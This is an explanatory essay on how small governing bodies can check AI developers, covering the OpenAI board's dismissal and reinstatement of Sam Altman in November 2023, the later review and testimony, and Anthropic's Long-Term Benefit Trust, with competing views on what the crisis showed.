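# Small governing bodies as checks on AI developers: the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

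## How a few people came to hold formal power over an AI company

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, build some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the world. Both sell their products for profit and have raised many billions of dollars from investors. Yet at each company, a handful of people whom the investors did not choose can appoint and remove all or most of the directors, who appoint and remove the chief executive. The founders arranged this because they thought AI might become dangerous, enormously valuable, or both, and they wanted someone to have the legal power to put a public purpose ahead of returns. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

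### What a board decides and what others carry out

A board of directors is the group with final legal responsibility for a corporation. It approves the largest contracts and share sales, hires the chief executive, and can dismiss that person if it loses confidence in them. Most directors have other jobs. They meet a few times a year, read what the managers send them, and vote.

When a board replaces a chief executive, the power to sign contracts passes to the new one immediately. But the company still depends on engineers coming to work under the new chief executive, managers passing on instructions, and investors and suppliers continuing to deal with it. *Formal authority* is the power that a charter, bylaw, contract or statute gives a body, whether or not the body can make its decision last. The usual way to resist it is an *exit threat*, a credible threat by staff, investors or partners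 to leave and take labour, money or computing power with them.

A *keyholder* is a person whose consent a powerful organisation or system needs before it can take a particular action. Directors rarely hold a key alone, since their colleagues can outvote them. They belong to a *small keyholder body*, which is a board, trust or committee of a few keyholders who decide together. Such a body can refuse only if enough of its members refuse at the same time, so its size and voting rule matter, as they did at OpenAI.

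### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity under Delaware law. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the founding certificate and the bylaws, the corporation's internal rules. The certificate ruled out capital stock and barred private persons from benefiting from the charity's income or assets. Without stock, OpenAI had no shareholders who could vote out its directors. The bylaws, in force from January 2016, made the sitting directors the corporation's only voting members, so they chose their own successors, and only they or a court could remove a director.

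By 2019 the charity wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid that it called a capped-profit company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in a new for-profit partnership, but their returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap went to the charity, whose board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their stakes as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

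The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the governing contract of a company in the OpenAI group, has a notice on its first page that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one.

As directors of a charity, the board members also had a legal duty to serve its charitable purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company must look after it for the benefit of its shareholders. A state attorney general can go to court if a charity's directors fail in that duty. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed a later restructuring, quotes Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023. He said that the charity's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors, that each director had to act for the mission, and that most directors were independent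 and held no equity. Although the letter's signatories were campaigning, they and Altman agreed on the directors' duty.

OpenAI's charity controlled its subsidiary because the governing documents put the charity's board in charge, not because it owned most of the shares, as an ordinary parent company does. In a later update, Not for Private Gain put the charity's stake at about 2% of the equity, based on 2023 press reports, plus the right to all profits above the caps.

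Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, in return for a capped share of future profits but no seat on the charity's board. Its leaders did not seem troubled by this. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told a Paris conference a week before the dismissal that a nonprofit deserved more confidence than a company under one person's control, a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

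Microsoft had no vote, but it still had influence because OpenAI depended on its investors for nearly everything it needed to operate. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's governance rules gave investors little say, but that they had a lot of say because they supplied the capital. Microsoft could also withhold the computing power on which OpenAI's technology ran.

The bylaws set different procedures for removing directors and officers. A majority of the directors, acting as members, could remove any other director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent. They did not have to meet or give notice. To dismiss an officer such as the chief executive, the board had to either vote at a meeting, normally with 48 hours' notice to every director, or get every director's written consent.

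Together, these rules let a majority of directors dismiss the chief executive without telling the losing side beforehand. The majority first signs a paper that removes the chief executive and any allies from the board. The remaining directors are then unanimous, so they can sign a second paper that dismisses the chief executive from the job. These rules come from the 2016 text, which capped the board at seven. OpenAI listed eight directors in 2019, so it had presumably amended that rule by then and may have amended others before 2023. The board still decided by majority in 2023, and the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, written just after the dismissal, gives this as the reason so few people could act.

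### Nine directors become six

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists ten names from OpenAI's 2021 tax filing, because the filing covers everyone who served during the year. The ten include both Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner, who appears to have taken over his seat.

Three of the nine then left. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). Will Hurd, a former member of Congress from Texas, had left by mid-July, after entering the presidential race. Hoffman publicly cited a possible conflict of interest, since he had co-founded a competing AI company. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Altman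 had insisted that he leave and that Hoffman was privately unhappy about it.

Six directors remained. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Toner, a strategy director at a research centre on technology and security; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

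A majority of six is four, so the three outsiders could not dismiss Altman by themselves, and the executives could not pass anything without winning over one of the outsiders. The table shows how the vote count changed over the year, assuming Altman and Brockman would both have opposed a dismissal.

| Period | Directors | Votes needed | Directors besides Altman and Brockman | Refusals among them that a dismissal could survive |
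|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| March to July 2023 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| From July 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

By the autumn, only Toner, D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever acting together could remove the chief executive, so any one of them could have stopped it by declining to sign. After they acted, Altman and Brockman were off the board, and any three of the four remaining members made a majority.

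The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd reduced the number of directors who had to agree to dismiss Altman, and to keep the plan secret, from five to four. On the old board of nine, the same four directors would have been one vote short, but any one of the three could have supplied it. In terms of votes, then, the departures decided the outcome only if all three would have refused. Semafor leans towards the view that the departures led to Altman's dismissal, suggesting that Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent it. That could well be right about Hoffman's influence.

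Altman had publicly defended the board's power to fire him. At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco in June 2023, an interviewer asked whether the world should trust him. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reports that he said it should not, that no one person should have that trust, and that he had no shares with extra votes. "The board can fire me," he went on. "I think that's important." Robison (2023), reporting on the same event for Fortune, adds that Altman held no equity in the company and said he did not mind.

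Earlier that month, at an event in Abu Dhabi, Altman had given a related reason for not selling shares to the public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that he expected OpenAI to make decisions on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that stock-market investors would find very strange. At Davos in January 2024, when an interviewer brought up his earlier remark that the board could fire him, Altman replied that it had done so (Fortune, 2024). So he knew about this power before the board used it, and thought it worth advertising. But it is easy to praise a power that nobody is using, and his earlier remarks don't show what he thought the staff or Microsoft would do if the board tried to use it.

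### Public benefit corporations and special shares

A company can give a few people this kind of control without putting a charity on top. Such arrangements often start with a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025, when the charity above it took the name OpenAI Foundation.

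People disagree about how much PBC status achieves. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its mission and consider everyone with a stake in it. *Not for Private Gain* objects that the public cannot enforce these duties. The letter argues that only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, and that shareholders have strong financial reasons to favour profit. Both accounts can be true. PBC status permits directors to put safety ahead of earnings and gives them some protection when they do, but on the letter's account nobody outside the company can make them do so, and much therefore depends on who picks the directors.

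An ordinary share carries a claim on the profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different rights in its charter. Founders commonly use classes with extra votes to keep control after selling most of the business, and Altman said he had no such votes. Special classes can also give control to a body with little or no financial interest in the company. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the commercial company's equity, but its special voting rights let it appoint every director of that company and replace them at any time.

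Special voting rights need protection because other shareholders may later try to amend them away. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI therefore includes charter language that protects the holder of the company's Class N stock, which carries special rights, from amendments that would disproportionately affect those rights.

Anthropic has given a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust has at most five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. It exercises this power through Class T stock, which carries votes but no claim on profits.

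On paper, both companies have people who can overrule the investors. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, agrees that the two have given their boards unusually wide discretion, but it also says that Microsoft and a workforce OpenAI could not replace helped bring Altman back. The questions for each company are who can say no, who can remove those people, and whether anyone has used the power against resistance. The more general question is whether a few people with legal power can restrain an AI developer when its employees and funders refuse to go along.

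## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

Toner, D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

The directors explained very little at the time. Most of what is publicly known about their reasons comes from sworn testimony that they and their former colleagues gave in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Musk claimed that the company's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject his claims because he had filed them too late, Local News Matters reports. The jurors decided the case on that issue alone, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the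 trial produced a lot of evidence about Altman's conduct but no ruling on whether he had misled his board.

### Why the four directors wanted Altman out

Toner testified that no single incident had decided the matter. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, she and her colleagues had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that when she joined the board in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 she and the others doubted that they could trust what the chief executive told them,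 which is a serious problem for a part-time board even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

Toner says the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said "planning" was the wrong word because removal was not feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Several members then left the board, which made it feasible, although he could not remember who they were. His testimony supports the view that the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd mattered.

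After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page document. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down if he heard about them. In the deposition, Sutskever said the action he had thought appropriate was "Termination." He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

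Accounts of the 52-page memo differ in some details. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence for the board, which makes the effort sound more deliberate than the deposition does. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages, which may include material outside the memo.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. This changes the public picture of her from 2023, when Fortune (2023) and others described an interim chief executive who moved to rehire Altman. Fortune (2025) later noted reports that she and Sutskever had both questioned Altman's suitability for the job. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive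 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, used the deposition to show how little Sutskever had checked. He had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. His only source was Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. He had also not spoken to several other people named in the document, because it "didn't occur" to him. He told Eddy that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. A large part of the document was therefore one executive's evidence, arranged by another. Murati later repeated the central complaints under oath, which partly addresses this weakness, but the directors did not have that testimony in November 2023.

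One complaint concerned safety approvals. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This appears to be an episode Sutskever had included in his document about GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced at a developers' event earlier in November 2023.

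It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo went without a safety review. Musk's lawyers said it did, but Sutskever testified that he did not know and had relied on secondhand knowledge of what Altman wanted. According to the Mendocino Voice, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, said that if Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's side could prove its facts.

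Toner had given a public account in May 2024, two years before the trial. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" by Altman and had supplied screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation.

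Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, supports Toner on one of these points. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release without any communication with the board. She is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk and has four children with him. But she had left the board months before the dismissal, so she had no vote of her own to justify.

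The startup fund was awkward for Altman because he had told Congress and the public that he held no equity in OpenAI. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged that statement to Congress on a similar ground, saying Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest in the company.

Altman rejects the general charge and told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. When Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI's fullest reply is its summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or security had not led to the dismissal. That conclusion is compatible with Murati's story about the safety review if the directors were troubled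 by a false statement from their chief executive rather than by any danger in the model.

All four witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever have founded competing AI companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. But Sutskever also had reasons to go easy on OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in the company when he gave his deposition and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

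Other motives may have played a part. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea. Within weeks he was working with her to remove Altman. Bloomberg News reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at the company in October.

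Press reports on 22 November linked the dismissal to a warning the board had received from people inside OpenAI about a breakthrough in a secret project called Q*, which could do school-level mathematics. Later evidence gives this explanation little support. Toner described a long pattern with no single cause, and WilmerHale concluded that the pace of development was not the reason.

### Friday 17 November

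Altman was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix when he joined a video call at about noon Pacific time. The directors dismissed him on the call, having given him five to ten minutes' warning. Within half an hour, Sutskever invited Brockman, the board's chair, to a second call and told him what had happened. Brockman had not known about the plan.

The public announcement followed within the hour. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman would leave his job and the board, and that Murati would immediately become interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Brockman would step down as board chair but keep his job at the company. The directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering the board's work. They gave no example. They said they expected a seamless transition.

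Microsoft received very little notice, and its share price fell.

Brockman resigned a few hours later from the job that the board had left him. "Based on today's news, I quit," he wrote to employees in a note that he also posted on X and that Fortune (2023) quotes. That evening The Information reported three more departures, including that of the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). The other two were the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

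Sutskever defended Altman's dismissal at a company-wide meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. McCauley testified that she and other directors meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup." She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is weak evidence of what the two men said.

At a separate meeting, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner replied, in even blunter terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at the time was "definitely" no.

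### The weekend of 18 and 19 November

Altman had gone back to his house in San Francisco, where, according to The New Yorker, he planned his return with Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, the communications consultant Chris Lehane, former OpenAI staff and a legal team. Microsoft and several investors, including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, wanted him back. An internal memo to staff, obtained by Axios, stated that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance. This may have been meant to calm people, but it made the board's one stated reason harder to understand.

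On Saturday The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had missed a deadline for doing so. Altman was reportedly unsure about going back. He wanted a new board if he did.

Also that weekend, probably on the Saturday, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. The first reports said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the board down. Sutskever, who joined a call with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said instead that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. His account is one person's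 recollection, given two years later.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The dispute was now largely about who would sit on the board. Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were pressing for new directors, Bloomberg News reported, and Altman's return also depended on the board clearing him of wrongdoing. Murati intended to rehire Altman and Brockman and talked to D'Angelo about it. During these days Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Ortutay and O'Brien say the exchange became one of the trial's most popular jokes.

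The directors refused to give way on Sunday and replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dates his appointment to Monday, while American reports placed the board's decision on Sunday night. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, had reportedly turned down approaches from the board. Dozens of employees announced their resignations.

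### Monday 20 and Tuesday 21 November

Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, and that Brockman, Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor would join him. Fortune later called this Altman's "brief stint at Microsoft", which probably makes it sound more settled than it was. In a message that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman wrote that Microsoft's leaders had been ready to take everyone in if his group could not achieve its "primary goal". This suggests that the job at Microsoft was a fallback and that the group had aimed throughout for a return to OpenAI.

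On the same Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of them, although he was still a director himself. He publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, and he testified in 2026 that he had signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction. The other three directors could still outvote him, so his change of mind did not by itself bring Altman back.

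Shear said he would start an investigation into the dismissal, and he denied that a disagreement over safety had caused it. He also said the board supported him in commercializing OpenAI's models. Altman later thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement.

The two sides reached an agreement in principle on Tuesday evening in California, less than four and a half days after the call to Las Vegas. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported it by 1:51 a.m. on Wednesday in New York, which was 10:51 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco. This is why some accounts date Altman's return to 21 November and others to 22 November.

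### The terms of the settlement

Altman got his job back, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman also agreed to an investigation into the events and his own conduct.

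These arrangements took formal effect on 29 November. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Brockman returned to run the company alongside Altman. Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor had also come back. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers. He wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped to keep working with him, but Sutskever left in May 2024.

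| Period | Directors of the charity | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call on 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | Altman |
| 17 to 21 November 2023 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | Murati, then Shear |
| From late November 2023 | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor | Altman |
| From March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers, Taylor | Altman |

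The old directors approved all of this themselves. California Insider reports that Altman, questioned by OpenAI's lawyer in 2026, said the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. No court, regulator or shareholder vote overruled the four directors, who kept their formal authority and used it, under pressure, to reverse their own decision. Altman had earlier described the events on a podcast as a kind of governance failure, since the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work."

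The compromise was less one-sided than the departures from the board make it appear. According to The New Yorker, Altman had insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal should resign. But D'Angelo stayed, and Altman had to accept a board without himself on it and an inquiry into his conduct. The board, however, had given up its decision to remove him, and the people who had complained to it now worked for him again.

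### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the special committee that oversaw the review, and on 8 December they hired WilmerHale to carry it out. Neither had been a director when the old board dismissed Altman, but both had taken part in the November negotiations. In his message of 29 November, Altman had thanked them for putting their lives on hold to support the mission. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

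On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. They concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

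WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This seems inconsistent with the "deliberative review process" described in the statement of 17 November, yet the lawyers concluded that the statement had accurately set out the board's decision and reasons. Presumably they meant that the directors had honestly reported why they acted. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

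The central conclusion was that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that would oblige it to do so, so the finding leaves open whether dismissing Altman was a reasonable choice. OpenAI's summary also contains no finding on whether he had lied to the directors or to Murati. OpenAI did not publish a report, so Fortune (2024) and other outlets could quote only this summary.

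It is unclear how much the new directors saw. OODA Loop reported that WilmerHale submitted a report on the day of the announcement. OpenAI wrote that the firm had briefed the special committee several times. The New Yorker found in 2026 that the review had produced no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman remembered that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this.

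The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board expressed full confidence in both men and gave Altman back his seat, less than four months after he lost it, but did not give Brockman a seat. Three directors from outside the company joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

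OpenAI said the three had experience leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company until the end of 2024, testified that the board's new members after Altman's return lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had.

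## Three views of what the crisis showed

People who agree about what happened in those five days still disagree about what it showed. The public-law view is that no body inside a company can withstand financial pressure and opposition from the company's own staff, so the final check on an AI developer must be public law. The design view is that OpenAI's board was badly designed, and that a body with disinterested members, clear powers and a narrow task could withstand such pressure. The consent view is that a handful of unelected people should not be able to overturn an organisation that nearly all its members want to keep, so the reversal was a healthy check on the board. Hardly anyone has argued for the whole of one view in one place, and some people hold parts of two.

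### The public-law view

After they lost, Toner and McCauley argued for public law as a check on AI companies. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, they stood by their decision to remove Altman but argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, Business Insider reports. They praised private efforts to develop AI responsibly, but expected that without outside oversight self-regulation would "end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", as quoted by TIME. Toner has also called for outside auditors, so that AI companies are not "just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop. The argument is convenient for both women, because their own mistakes matter less if no board could have won. But others without that motive had already reached a similar conclusion. Ten days after the dismissal, Skeet (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's board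 might have been dysfunctional* that the board had chosen rightly and that its defeat showed how easily profit beats ethics in AI.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI, explains in more detail why a board would lose. It starts from a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. If such a company avoids a harmful but profitable practice, a bidder who plans to adopt it can offer the shareholders a high price. Each shareholder knows that their own sale will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the practice sell. Directors who foresee this adopt the practice themselves, before a bidder can replace them. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and their remedies involve taking power away from ordinary shareholders.

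OpenAI and Anthropic both did that, but the chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. Both companies had also given stakes in their future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supplied computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple an AI developer by leaving.

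Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, had already made a related point about rivals in December 2023. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's article for Jotwell, explains that Tallarita saw Microsoft's plan to hire Altman as close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's rules do not follow its staff to their next employer. With these pieces together, the case is as follows:

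1. An AI company needs scarce engineers and enormous amounts of computing power, and a young company has to pay for them partly with stakes in its future profits.
2. The engineers and suppliers then want profits as much as any investor does, and they can stop the company working by leaving.
3. If they leave, a rival can hire the staff and continue the same work without the first company's restrictions.
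4. Directors can bind only their own company. When staff and suppliers resist, the directors must either give way or lose the organisation.
5. A company that restricted its own pursuit of profit tightly enough to prevent this would raise less money than rivals that left the matter vague.
6. A law applies to every company in its territory, so staff and investors cannot escape it by moving to a competitor.

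Therefore the final check on an AI developer has to be public law.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry mainly about boards that do too much, but one of their arguments lends some support to the case for a law that covers everyone. They point out that if only one or two companies have a body that can turn down profitable work for the sake of a mission, rivals without one will rush to take that work.

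*Amoral Drift* looks for ways to repair the incentives from inside the company before it turns to the state. The company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. But somebody has to measure safety, a board that has drifted would be a poor choice, and some dangers may take decades to appear. The company could instead borrow money on unusual terms and pay its staff in cash. It would owe nothing on some bonds if it met its social goals, and others would turn into shares if it abandoned its mission. Finding enough investors who want to lend on those terms would be difficult. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

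Tallarita's second argument does not depend on staff or money. No contract can foresee everything, so company law gives somebody the right to decide what happens to an asset when something unforeseen occurs. That right is of little use if the asset is an AI system that nobody can control any longer. Even a board that had prevailed over Altman, Microsoft and the employees might be unable to switch it off. He recommends legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards, though according to Board Agenda he still thinks that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase". A government could not switch off an uncontrollable system either, so this argument supports rules about what companies may build more than it supports changing who has the authority to shut a system down.

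The weakest part of the case is the assumption that legal regulation will be effective. Financial interests that can outlast a board's opposition can also pay for lobbying. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends the lasting importance of outside regulation but also warns against letting corporations undermine it. The evidence that boards must lose comes largely from one company, and *Amoral Drift* admits that it can only speculate about what happened there.

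If the public-law view is right, Anthropic's trust and similar bodies will keep their powers only while they avoid using them to block something that staff and funders badly want. *Amoral Drift* predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will move towards maximising profit, whatever their charters require. The best evidence against this view would be a refusal that cost the company a lot of money and was not reversed. A long period without conflict would prove little, because staff and funders have no reason to resist a body that has never opposed them.

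### The design view

The main statements of the design view predate the crisis, so nobody wrote them to explain away OpenAI's failure. Anthropic described its trust in September 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, followed at the end of October, three weeks before the dismissal. The three had designed and drafted the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they knew its purpose well but were hardly impartial about its merits.

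Anthropic's reasoning begins with people who are not parties to any contract. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over what it costs them to deal with it. The public has no way to charge an AI developer for a risk to national security or for a large economic disruption. The company argued that the larger these outside effects are, the less anyone should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the public. Its case, with a later premise about OpenAI added, is this:

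1. AI could bring great harm or great benefit to people who have no contract with its developer and no means of bargaining with it.
2. In an ordinary company only the shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, who therefore have strong reasons to put shareholders first.
3. Laws and social norms have not caught up with AI, so a company that wants a restraint now has to build one.
4. Safety and commercial success usually go together. They come apart mainly in extreme events, so the restraining body can leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on who sits on the board.
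5. People with no financial stake in the company can choose those directors without profiting from a dangerous decision.
6. OpenAI's board had a worse design. The people who guarded the mission also had to supervise and dismiss the chief executive themselves, and by November 2023 departures had left the board small and unbalanced.

Therefore OpenAI's defeat counts against OpenAI's board in particular, and a small body with disinterested members, clear powers and a narrow task can hold.

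Other people made the comparison with OpenAI after the crisis. Dario Amodei told TIME that watching it had made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances made it much harder for the same thing to happen there. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* observed that OpenAI's board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but had arguably shifted away from the corporate side by the time it fired Altman. A fuller board might have included someone who could predict how Microsoft would react.

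Disinterested members don't fully explain the difference, though, since most of OpenAI's directors held no equity either. Anthropic also divided responsibilities, so that trustees choose directors and directors supervise the chief executive. A trustee who distrusted the chief executive would have to persuade other trustees, who would then have to persuade or replace directors. This would be slower than at OpenAI, where the directors acted by signing two papers on a Friday, and more people could object. The trustees also have a broad right to request information from the company, with some exceptions, whereas McCauley complained that OpenAI's board depended on what its chief executive chose to tell it.

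During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. According to TIME, one of his reasons was that directors elected by the trust still owe duties to the shareholders, so they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's directors had. TIME also notes a drawback, which is that in practice these directors will face incentives similar to those of the rest of the board.

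So the claim that a body can "hold" is ambiguous. It may mean that the company avoids a public collapse, which is the assurance worried investors wanted from Israel. It could also mean that the body can refuse something the company badly wants and make the refusal last. The duties that reassure investors about a collapse may well make a lasting refusal less likely, so Israel's answer is not enough for someone who values the trust as a safety check.

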